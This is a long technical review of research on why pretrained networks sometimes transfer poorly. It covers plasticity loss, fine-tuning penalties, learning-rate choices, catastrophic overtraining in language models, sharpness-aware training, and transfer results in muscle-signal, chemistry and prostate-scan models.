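- **Lost curvature.** Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. On a plateau, slope and curvature are both close to zero in most directions, so a small step neither lowers the loss nor reaches a place where the next step would.

Weight growth has a simple formula in networks where normalisation makes the outputs independent of the overall size of the weights. The effective learning rate, which determines how fast the network's behaviour changes, is then

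effective rate = η/|w|² for plain gradient descent

effective rate = η/|w| for optimisers such as Adam

Here |w| is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size and η stays the same, plain gradient descent learns a quarter as fast. Shrinking a ResNet's weights can also affect its training even when its predictions stay the same, because halving the weights (λ = 0.5) quadruples the effective learning rate.

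Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, used this relationship to repair warm starts without shrinking the weights or adding noise. They trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. They rescaled every layer's weights to their original size after each update and raised the learning rate again at the start of the second stage. The final accuracy no longer depended on how much data the first stage had used. Omitting either step made the results worse. Without rescaling, the weights had grown during the first stage, and a similar-sized update changed the features less.

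A higher learning rate can also move a network out of a narrow minimum. If the loss near a minimum has curvature h, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. When η is above 2/h, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. The worse minimum in the one-weight example, at w = 0.96, has a curvature of about 7.1, so gradient descent cannot settle there with a learning rate above about 0.28.

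In another experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 117. It memorised its training examples almost at once but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Several hundred thousand steps later, raising the learning rate to 0.01 led to perfect answers on the unseen pairs, but raising it to 0.001 did not. Large enough updates can therefore move a network out of a poor solution even after it has fitted its training data.

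None of the four signs reliably identifies the cause. In the warm-start experiments, networks with relatively more silent units did not necessarily have a large generalisation gap. *AltNet* describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown. The problem may also be less severe than laboratory tests suggest, because most of those tests switch abruptly between tasks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less plasticity loss when the task changed gradually. Fine-tuning a base model on a new task is usually an abrupt change, so this finding offers limited reassurance.

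### Early layers can help while later layers hurt

Different layers of one pretrained network can have opposite effects on learning a new task. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 different images. Before fine-tuning, they rescaled the weights to their original size so that a change in effective learning rate could not explain the results. The pretrained network learned the second set faster than a network trained from scratch with one choice of initial weight scale and number of random classes, but more slowly with another. When the second set had correct labels, the pretrained network's final accuracy on new images was lower in both cases.

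The speedup came mainly from the early layers. Even with random labels, the first layer learned which patterns of light and colour vary together in small patches of an image. The researchers proved for an idealised kind of data that the main directions of variation in the first-layer weights align with those in the inputs, and they measured the same alignment on real images. In a small network, they replaced the pretrained filters with random ones that had the same variances and correlations, and kept almost all of the speedup.

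Useful starting weights can even be constructed from the images alone. In a small network with all three convolutional layers initialized this way, accuracy on new images after 100 training steps was 40%, compared with 31% from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%.

The harm came from the later layers, where many units had specialised in a few of the memorised images. As soon as training switched to the second set, activity in these layers dropped sharply. In the slow-learning case, many units stayed inactive, so the network lost part of its capacity. Widening the last hidden layer, up to 1,024 units, reduced the problem because enough units remained active.

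Random labels exaggerate the damage, but the result still supports practitioners' long-standing habit of being more willing to replace a base model's later layers than its early ones. It also helps explain why no single shrink factor suits every network, because the same λ applies to every layer.

### Penalties for keeping and for changing

Shrinking the weights and raising the learning rate both make a network change more. A different group of methods deliberately keeps it close to the base model. The best known, L2-SP, replaces weight decay on the encoder with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights w₀:

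penalty = (β/2)|w − w₀|²

The head has no pretrained weights, so L2-SP applies ordinary weight decay to it. L2-SP helps keep useful pretrained features from being overwritten when there is little target data, but it preserves features that are useless for the new task just as strongly.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 on photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene. L2-SP gave higher error than weight decay, particularly with little training data. The researchers used singular value decomposition to find out which parts carried over from pretraining were unhelpful. This method splits a table of numbers into separate patterns and gives each a singular value, which measures how much of the table that pattern accounts for.

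In the early layers, the main patterns in the weights had hardly changed direction after fine-tuning. In the last layers, only those with large singular values had stayed put. The researchers then decomposed the features that the networks computed for batches of images. Networks fine-tuned on more data had smaller values at the bottom of the range, as if training had suppressed the weakest patterns by itself. With few images it had not. Their method, batch spectral shrinkage, adds a penalty to do the same job:

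penalty = c(σ₁² + … + σₖ²)

where σ₁ to σₖ are the k smallest singular values in the batch and c sets the strength. In their main experiments k was 1 and c was 0.001.

Suppose an encoder gives two images the features (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first feature is the same for both images and has a singular value of √18, or about 4.2. The second has a singular value of √2, or about 1.4, so the penalty pushes it towards zero. This helps if the second feature is an accident of pretraining. But that feature is also the only one that distinguishes the two images, so the penalty does harm if the task depends on it.

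The table shows how many points of accuracy spectral shrinkage added to fine-tuning with weight decay.

| Target task | 15% of training images | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | +3.8 | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| Bird species | +2.5 | +3.7 | +0.8 |
| Aircraft | +0.8 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Pet breeds | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Dog breeds | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The small gains on dogs and pets fit the explanation, because ImageNet contains many dog breeds and most of the inherited features are relevant. Completely removing the weakest patterns helped on dogs when data were scarce but could reduce accuracy when data were plentiful, which is the risk in the two-image example. Chen and colleagues call the problem negative transfer, but they did not compare against a model trained from scratch, so their results show only that some inherited features are worth suppressing.

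*Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, 2023) compared a fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch on the same bird photographs. For 3.08% of the test images, about 178, the network trained from scratch was right and the fine-tuned one was wrong. As with the hidden negative transfer on tweets, some of this is ordinary disagreement between networks. In the examples the researchers examined, the fine-tuned network had missed a detail it had learned poorly from ImageNet, such as neck colour, or had been misled by an object that often appears with another kind of bird, such as a feeder. A more elaborate fine-tuning method reduced the share only to 2.74%.

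### The learning rate should depend on the task

The learning rate also controls how much of the base model survives, and the best setting varies enormously. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, searched over learning rate, momentum and weight decay on seven image tasks. They combined the first two into one number, also called the effective learning rate:

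η′ = η/(1 − m)

where m is the momentum. It reflects how momentum lengthens the steps, whereas the effective rate used by Lyle and colleagues reflects the size of the weights. A common choice for fine-tuning is η = 0.01 with m = 0.9, which gives η′ = 0.1.

For a ResNet with 101 layers, pretrained on ImageNet, the best values were:

| Target task | Similarity to ImageNet | Best η′ |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 0.862 | 0.001 |
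| 256 kinds of common object | 0.892 | 0.005 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.856 | 0.01 |
| Bird species | 0.860 | 0.05 |
| Flowers | 0.844 | 0.1 |
| Car models | 0.845 | 0.5 |
| Aircraft | 0.840 | 1.0 |

The similarity score compares the features that a pretrained network computes for the two sets of images. It predicts the best rate only roughly, but the tasks least like ImageNet needed rates up to 1,000 times as high as those for the most similar tasks. Using the wrong rate raised the error considerably. With η = 0.01, setting the momentum to zero cut the error on dogs from 17.2% to 11.0% but raised it on aircraft from 17.6% to 20.6%. An engineer who used one default for both tasks could easily blame the base model for errors caused by the setting.

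The best learning rate η′ depends on both the source and target tasks. For birds, it fell to 0.005 with a base model trained on wildlife photographs but rose to 0.5 with one trained on photographs of places. Networks trained from scratch needed much higher rates, which were similar for all the targets.

Li and colleagues also compared weight decay with L2-SP, tuning both. On dogs, L2-SP's error was 13.9% and weight decay's was 16.8%. On birds, cars, flowers and aircraft, the two differed by at most about half a point. Part of L2-SP's advantage on similar tasks may come from a lower effective learning rate, because it keeps the weights from shrinking. On indoor scenes, L2-SP was 1.2 points better, but Chen and colleagues had found it worse. The benefit of staying near the base model therefore seems to depend on tuning and the amount of data as well as on the task.

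Warm starts seem to break the rule that similar tasks need small changes. Half of CIFAR-10 is very similar to the whole of it, yet a network that stayed close to the first-round weights did worse. The difference probably depends on how much the first dataset can add to the second. ImageNet is far larger than the dog collection, which has 12,000 training images, so the base model has learned things that the target data cannot teach. In the warm-start experiment, the target data include every image from the first round and as many again, so training from scratch can learn everything the inherited weights contain, and keeping them can only save time.

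### Training the head first

A replacement head starts with random weights, and while it is learning, its errors also change the encoder. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied how such a network performs on images unlike those used for fine-tuning. Their remedy is to train a linear head on the frozen encoder, then fine-tune the whole network from that starting point.

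A small linear network shows how the distortion arises. It has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which the head multiplies by v. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has produced the perfect feature, b = (1, 1), so the head only needs to learn v = 2. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with the label 2.

If the head starts at zero and all the weights train together, v and b₁ both grow until their product is 2. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Because x₂ is zero, b₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1. The network gives the right answer for (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Training the head alone gives v = 2 and leaves b at (1, 1), which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from that point changes nothing, because the training error is already zero.

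Kumar and colleagues studied two-layer linear networks with perfect pretrained features and training data that leave some input directions uncovered. They proved that fine-tuning from a random head produces some error on unfamiliar data throughout training, so stopping early cannot prevent it. The error is zero if fine-tuning starts with a trained head, but they could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features.

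They then tested the methods on real images. One network learned to classify sketches and then had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. Another learned from satellite images of North America and then had to classify images of Africa and Europe. These are the average accuracies, in percent, on six sets of images like the fine-tuning data and ten sets that differed from it:

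| Method | Like the fine-tuning data | Unlike it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear head on a frozen encoder | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training the head first helps mainly on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, it added only 0.6 points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning and a frozen encoder both did better than training from scratch, so the problem that training the head first corrects is not negative transfer in the strict sense.

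The measurements partly support the explanation. On one animal dataset, training the head first changed the encoder's features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Using the unfamiliar images to choose the best stopping point raised ordinary fine-tuning's average accuracy only to 61.3%, while a frozen encoder chosen the same way reached 67.1%. But in the linear model, features in directions outside the training data do not change at all, whereas in the real network the features of unfamiliar images changed almost as much as those of familiar ones (0.0167 against 0.0188). That difference seems small for the loss of accuracy it is meant to explain.

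A frozen encoder did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the two unfamiliar sets that closely resembled the fine-tuning data. Training the head first still did best on one of them, a second collection modelled on CIFAR-10, with 93.5% against 92.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 82.7% for a frozen encoder. But training the head first did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at classifying new satellite images of North America, with 51.8% against 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features may have been poor for that task. If so, a method that changes the features less is less able to replace them.

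## When longer pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune

Longer pretraining usually improves a base model, but past some point it can make the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues named this effect catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They compared the model with an earlier checkpoint of itself, so this is negative transfer only in the weaker sense. A language model trained from random weights on the fine-tuning data alone would almost certainly do far worse than any of their fine-tuned checkpoints.

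Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a fixed amount of computing, about 20 tokens per weight gives roughly the lowest pretraining loss. Developers often use far more, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

### A better base model and a worse fine-tuned one

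The main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues took six of these, pretrained on 40 billion to 3 trillion tokens, and trained each to follow instructions using Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 requests and responses. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint.

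Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining continued. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining brought no lasting benefit.

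The AlpacaEval score is the share of requests for which a larger language model rates the tested model's answer above a reference answer. The usual reference answers, from GPT-4, would have been rated higher nearly every time, so the researchers used answers from a fine-tuned model of the same architecture as the tested model. The drop is therefore a small decrease in how often the tested model's answers were rated above those of a similar model.

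AlpacaEval measures the target task, so the drop there means the later checkpoint had become a worse starting point for learning it. The drop on ARC is forgetting, because the fine-tuning data were not meant to teach science. When the researchers fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, they found only forgetting. Scores on the image questions kept rising with longer pretraining, but later checkpoints lost more of their ability on text. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, that loss was larger than the gain from the extra pretraining.

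A 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such drop up to 3 trillion tokens. This does not rule out a drop in larger models, because OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500 tokens per weight and the larger model had reached only a little over 400. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) gives weak evidence that this ratio matters. In that paper, models that had already seen more tokens per weight generally gained less from further training on recent text, with one exception among six.

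### The same change does more damage

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all come from one training run in which the learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights. They trained each model in a separate run, with a set number of tokens between 4 and 128 billion, all from web text, and ended every run with a learning rate of zero.

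They first added random noise to these models' weights instead of fine-tuning them. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights at initialisation, so every model received the same amount regardless of how long it had trained. Then they measured perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

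The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, which the researchers call progressive sensitivity. When models had trained on few tokens, the base model improved faster than the damage grew, so longer pretraining still lowered perplexity after the noise. With many tokens, the damage grew faster and perplexity after the noise rose. Perplexity therefore followed a U-shaped curve as the number of tokens increased. With more noise, the curve turned upwards at a smaller number of tokens.

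Fine-tuning gave a similar pattern. At a given learning rate, the weights moved roughly the same distance however long pretraining had lasted, but perplexity on web text rose more in models pretrained for longer. At high enough rates, the U-shaped curve appeared again, sometimes for the new task as well.

Choosing the best learning rate for each model, as an engineer normally would, removed some of the harm. With the rate tuned for the new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets the researchers show: maths problems, Python code, film reviews and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on the new task itself got worse on only two. Forgetting was therefore more common in these experiments than a failure to learn. A lower learning rate could reduce forgetting further, but the model often learned the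 new task less well.

### A linear network with a U-shaped curve

Springer and colleagues explained the curve with a two-layer linear network, trained so that the product of its weight matrices, W₁W₂, matches a d × d target matrix A. Singular value decomposition splits A into d patterns with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. When the weights start small, gradient descent learns these patterns roughly one at a time, strongest first. The loss is the squared difference between W₁W₂ and A, so learning pattern n lowers it by σₙ².

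Now add independent noise with variance γ² to every weight. Noise in one layer is multiplied by the weights in the other, and every learned pattern makes those weights larger. Learning pattern n therefore also increases the damage from noise, by 2dγ²σₙ. In the idealised case, the loss after noise changes by

2dγ²σₙ − σₙ²

This is negative for strong patterns and positive once σₙ falls below 2dγ², because the improvement depends on the square of a pattern's strength and so shrinks faster than the damage, which depends only on the strength, as patterns get weaker.

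Suppose d = 4, the patterns have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the noise variance γ² is 0.15. Then 2dγ² is 1.2, and the two weakest patterns fall below it.

| Patterns learned | Loss before noise | Damage from noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 1.44 | 22.69 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 6.24 | 11.49 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 8.64 | 9.89 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 9.84 | 10.09 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 10.44 | 10.44 |

Learning the third pattern improves the base model by 1.00 but adds 1.20 to the damage, so stopping after two patterns gives the best result. If the noise variance were a quarter as large, 2dγ² would be 0.3 and all four patterns would be worth learning.

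In this model, the target task has the same patterns as the source task but with different strengths. Unlike noise, fine-tuning moves each learned pattern to its new strength and leaves unlearned patterns at zero. Suppose a pattern has strength 1 in the source task and 3 in the target task. If pretraining stops before learning the pattern, it stays at 0 and contributes (0 − 1)² = 1 to the source loss after fine-tuning. If pretraining learns the pattern, fine-tuning moves it to 3, and it contributes (3 − 1)² = 4.

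The extra pretraining caused more forgetting, but it also helped with the new task. Without it, the network would not learn the pattern, and its target loss would be 9 instead of zero. The linear model therefore explains why longer pretraining can increase forgetting, but not why OLMo-1B became worse at following instructions.

A penalty for moving away from the pretrained network reduces forgetting. If the penalty has the same weight as the target loss, the pattern settles at 2, halfway between the two tasks, and contributes 1 to each loss. Springer and colleagues proved that this kind of penalty delays the point at which more pretraining does harm, but also makes the network fit the target task less well. Without a penalty, the harm is inevitable if the two tasks differ enough.

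### Too many tokens or too low a learning rate?

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining because this gives a lower final loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay makes the model fragile. In many networks, sharpness (the maximum curvature of the loss) rises during training to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. Above this limit, gradient descent cannot settle. Halving the learning rate doubles the limit, so the weights can move into a sharper region, where the same change to the weights raises the loss more.

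To test this, they estimated the sharpness of checkpoints from five language models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run and lowered it only near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase, even as they trained on more tokens, and rose sharply when the rate began to fall. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3's checkpoints, forgetting increased suddenly from the same point in training.

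Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Developers often also change the training data near the end of pretraining, which could contribute to the forgetting. The paper does not report how well the fine-tuned models handled new instructions, so its results cover only forgetting.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the schedule directly by pretraining models on the same number of tokens with and without learning rate decay. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, searching for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The table compares the constant schedule with the best of six decaying schedules at each stage, in points of average benchmark score.

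| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The weaker base model scored slightly higher after fine-tuning in every comparison. Models trained with decay were two to three times as sharp as those trained without it. Among the 1-billion-weight models, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.709), though this comparison included only a few models.

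Experiments with smaller models also suggest that the learning rate schedule matters. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) lowered the learning rate over different fractions of a 192-billion-token run. Lowering it over 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best tradeoff between learning new code and forgetting old text. Raising the peak learning rate also improved that tradeoff, even when it made the base model worse.

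The number of tokens still matters. All of Springer's small models finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those with longer pretraining were more fragile, so a low final rate cannot fully explain the fragility. But these runs do not completely separate the effect of more tokens from that of low learning rates, because each schedule was stretched to fit its token budget. The 128-billion-token run spent 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as the 4-billion-token run, which gave sharpness more time to grow.

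The two causes most likely work together, with low learning rates letting the model become fragile and longer training at those rates making it more so. Extra tokens seem to do much less harm when the learning rate is constant, although the evidence for this comes mainly from SmolLM3 and Apertus. OLMo-1B's token count rose as its learning rate fell, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from each cause.

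Sharpness is also an incomplete measure of fragility. For a small change to the weights, the damage to the old task is approximately

½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

The real damage was well above this estimate in one of Springer's models, which was fine-tuned on news articles, and below it in most of the models that Watts and colleagues fine-tuned on code. Both groups found that the formula became less accurate as the weights changed more. The curvature at the starting point does not determine the shape of the loss surface further away.

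### Choosing pretraining settings for the fine-tuned model

If a slightly worse base model can be a better starting point, developers should choose pretraining settings, such as weight decay, by the results after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including reasoning about maths and medicine. On the reasoning tasks, the best strength was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for one pretrained on 140, compared with the usual 0.1.

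In that last model, the usual weight decay gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609. Raising weight decay to 0.3 increased the loss to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706, yet both of these models did better after fine-tuning. The experiments measured how well the models learned new tasks rather than how much they forgot, so they show that pretraining settings also affect learning.

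Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay helped because it made information in the features easier for a linear classifier to read, simplified the matrices that control which words the model attends to, and reduced overfitting to the pretraining text. The last effect fits Kwok and colleagues' suspicion that overfitting was why longer pretraining had made some of their language models less stable. Smaller weights also raise the effective learning rate, so strong weight decay may work partly like a higher learning rate.

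It is also possible to reduce sharpness directly, as Watts and colleagues did with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This steers training away from narrow valleys, where the loss rises steeply over a short distance. The extra gradient calculation roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

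The researchers compared SAM with AdamW, a standard version of Adam with weight decay, in models of 20 to 150 million weights. When 60-million-weight models pretrained on 192 billion tokens learned to write code, their pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM. Both models reached the same loss on the code, so the smaller rise with SAM was not due to learning less. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. It also remained among base models with the same pretraining loss, which rules out the explanation that SAM simply trained more slowly and so acted like early stopping.

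SAM can reduce forgetting even when it is used only in the last part of pretraining. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell, using either the standard optimiser or SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model was slightly worse, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2. But it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. It also lost 40% less performance when the researchers compressed its weights to 4 bits each. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on text about music, so flatter minima do not protect against every change.

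The choice of optimiser matters even without SAM. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix by a similar amount in every direction. Across nearly 600 pretraining runs, Muon consistently reached a lower pretraining loss. With small amounts of pretraining data, Muon's models also learned new tasks with less forgetting, but with enough data AdamW's models did better. On a set of maths questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per weight in models with 30 million weights, and at only 10 in models with 600 million. A poor choice of optimiser may therefore still harm larger models, but the comparison does not show when longer pretraining becomes harmful with either optimiser.

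Changing the fine-tuning can help too. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and replaced the abrupt switch to new data with a gradual one:

loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × instruction loss

α starts at zero and rises steadily to 1 early in fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning, later checkpoints did worse, as Springer and colleagues had found. With the gradual switch, performance held steady or improved as pretraining got longer, and the last checkpoint gave the best result on one of the two instruction datasets. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning also reduced the decline. The drop in OLMo-1B therefore depended on how its later checkpoints were fine-tuned. Both remedies need the original pretraining data or a substitute for it, but downloaded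 models often come with only the weights.

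## What predicts whether a base model will transfer

Engineers could determine which base model to use by fine-tuning every candidate and training a baseline from scratch beside each one, but this takes a lot of compute. They therefore look for signs that are easier to measure, such as a model's accuracy on its source task or how closely its pretraining data resemble the new data. These signs can help rank base models, though not reliably, and most of them don't indicate whether training from scratch would have worked better.

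### Nine models tested on muscle signals

Electromyography records the electrical activity of muscles, usually through electrodes on the skin. *EMG-FM-Bench* tests whether networks can recognise gestures or movements in 19 collections of these recordings, mostly from three seconds of signal. It compares nine pretrained models, fine-tuned on each collection, with randomly initialised copies trained on the same data with the same procedure. Pretraining gave higher accuracy in 106 of the 171 comparisons (62%) and raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average, but the results varied greatly between models. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the 19 collections.

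| Model | Weights (millions) | Scratch | Fine-tuned | Transfer gain | Collections where pretraining helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2-S | 28 | 38.2 | 54.3 | +16.1 | 17 |
| Chronos-2-B | 120 | 40.4 | 56.5 | +16.0 | 18 |
| TimesFM | 200 | 31.6 | 37.9 | +6.3 | 15 |
| MOMENT-S | 40 | 57.4 | 60.1 | +2.7 | 13 |
| UniTS | 3.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | +2.3 | 15 |
| BRANT | over 500 | 20.8 | 22.8 | +2.0 | 12 |
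| PatchTST | about 1 | 30.7 | 30.1 | −0.6 | 7 |
| Lag-Llama | 2.5 | 42.6 | 38.0 | −4.6 | 6 |
| MOMENT-B | 125 | 57.3 | 46.8 | −10.5 | 3 |

MOMENT-S had the best average after fine-tuning, but most of that came from its architecture, which reached 57.4% without any pretraining. The two Chronos-2 models finished lower but gained far more from pretraining. MOMENT-B would look like a reasonable choice on a leaderboard because it had the fourth-best fine-tuned score of the nine models. However, the same network scored 10.5 points higher when trained from random weights. Across the nine models, the correlation between final accuracy and transfer gain was only 0.43.

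Size did not predict the gain either. The larger Chronos-2 model gained as much as the smaller one, but the larger MOMENT model lost accuracy while the smaller one gained. The apparent similarity of the pretraining data to the muscle data also did not predict the gain. BRANT learned from about a terabyte of electrical recordings made inside the brain, which seem closer to muscle signals than the general time series used for most of the other models. It had the lowest accuracy with or without pretraining, so its architecture or the way the researchers connected it to the muscle data may have been unsuitable.

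Even a model's average gain does not reliably predict its gain on a particular task. Lag-Llama lost 4.6 points on average, but pretraining raised its accuracy from 28.2% to 83.9% on one gesture dataset, 3DC, and lowered it from 44.3% to 5.8% on another, NinaPro DB7. The pretrained model's F1 score on NinaPro DB7, averaged over the gestures, was 0.5 out of 100, about what a network would get by giving nearly the same answer every time. That looks more like a failure to learn the task than a failure to generalise, although confirming it would require the training error.

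Some of the losses probably depend on the fine-tuning method. MOMENT-B averaged 52.2% accuracy with its encoder frozen and 46.8% with full fine-tuning, while the network trained from scratch reached 57.3%. A procedure that changed the pretrained weights less could have kept at least the frozen encoder's accuracy, which would have cut the loss from 10.5 points to 5.1.

### Pretraining data and pretraining objective

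Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them, which is much faster than solving the equations of quantum mechanics. In *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models*, Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several such networks on a reaction in which one chemical group displaces another. The 60 training examples showed the molecules only before and after the reaction, not during it. The researchers then tested the networks on finding the lowest-energy path between the two states, including the energy barrier at its highest point.

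A base model pretrained on the OMat24 dataset reproduced the barrier accurately, while one pretrained on an earlier dataset, MPTraj, gave an erratic energy profile under identical settings. Subject matter would have favored MPTraj, which contains a few separate molecules, whereas OMat24 contains only inorganic materials. Tompa and colleagues attribute the difference to OMat24's richer coverage of inorganic chemistry. Newer base models also did better than the earliest one on lithium battery materials, when each was fine-tuned on 500 arrangements of one compound and tested on related compounds. The models can differ in architecture as well as data, so these comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the dataset. They also do not show negative transfer, because they include no model trained from scratch.

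Another of their experiments did include a scratch baseline, and the result depended on a setting that has nothing to do with the quality of the base model. These networks split the energy of a material into two parts:

total energy = sum of the atoms' reference energies + interaction energy

The reference energy of an atom is its energy alone in a vacuum. The network predicts only the interaction energy. If an engineer estimates the reference energies by averaging over the new training data, in which the atoms are bound to each other, some of the interaction energy is counted as reference energy. On a collection of biological molecules, this gave hydrogen a reference energy of −16.4 electronvolts instead of −13.6. The pretrained network's predictions then no longer fit the new labels, and fine-tuning has to change its weights to compensate. A better method takes the difference between the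 pretrained network's predictions and the new labels and finds the correction for each element that best explains it, which gave −13.8 for hydrogen.

The researchers tried both methods on ice, with 25 training examples, and ran simulations to see whether the ice stayed intact.

| Starting weights | Reference energies | Stable at 100 kelvin | Stable while heating to 800 kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Averaged | Yes | No |
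| Pretrained | Averaged | No | No |
| Pretrained | Estimated with the base model | Yes | Yes |

All three fine-tuning methods gave the same pattern. With averaged reference energies, the pretrained networks failed a simulation that the network trained from scratch passed, which is negative transfer on that test. With the better estimate of those energies, the pretrained networks outperformed the one trained from scratch. The averaged values probably did less harm to the network trained from scratch because it started with random weights and had no earlier energy scale to unlearn. Models that looked successful by their validation errors still failed in simulation.

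The task a model learned during pretraining may matter as much as its data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, compared two models pretrained on prostate scans. ProFound had learned to fill in hidden parts of scans. ProViCNet had learned by contrastive training, which teaches an encoder to give similar features to related pieces of an image and different features to unrelated ones, and it had also used doctors' markings of tumours. The researchers adapted both to five tasks and measured how much the encoder's features changed:

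distance = average similarity within the old features + average similarity within the new features − 2 × average similarity between old and new

Similarity is close to 1 for nearly identical features and close to 0 for very different ones, so unchanged features have a distance of zero. For ProFound, the distance was 0.006 for correcting distorted scans and 0.80 for grading how suspicious a scan looked. For ProViCNet, it was 0.78 for correcting distortion and 0.11 for grading. Each model's features changed least on the tasks that most resembled its pretraining. Smaller changes went with larger performance gains, with a correlation stronger than −0.8 for each model.

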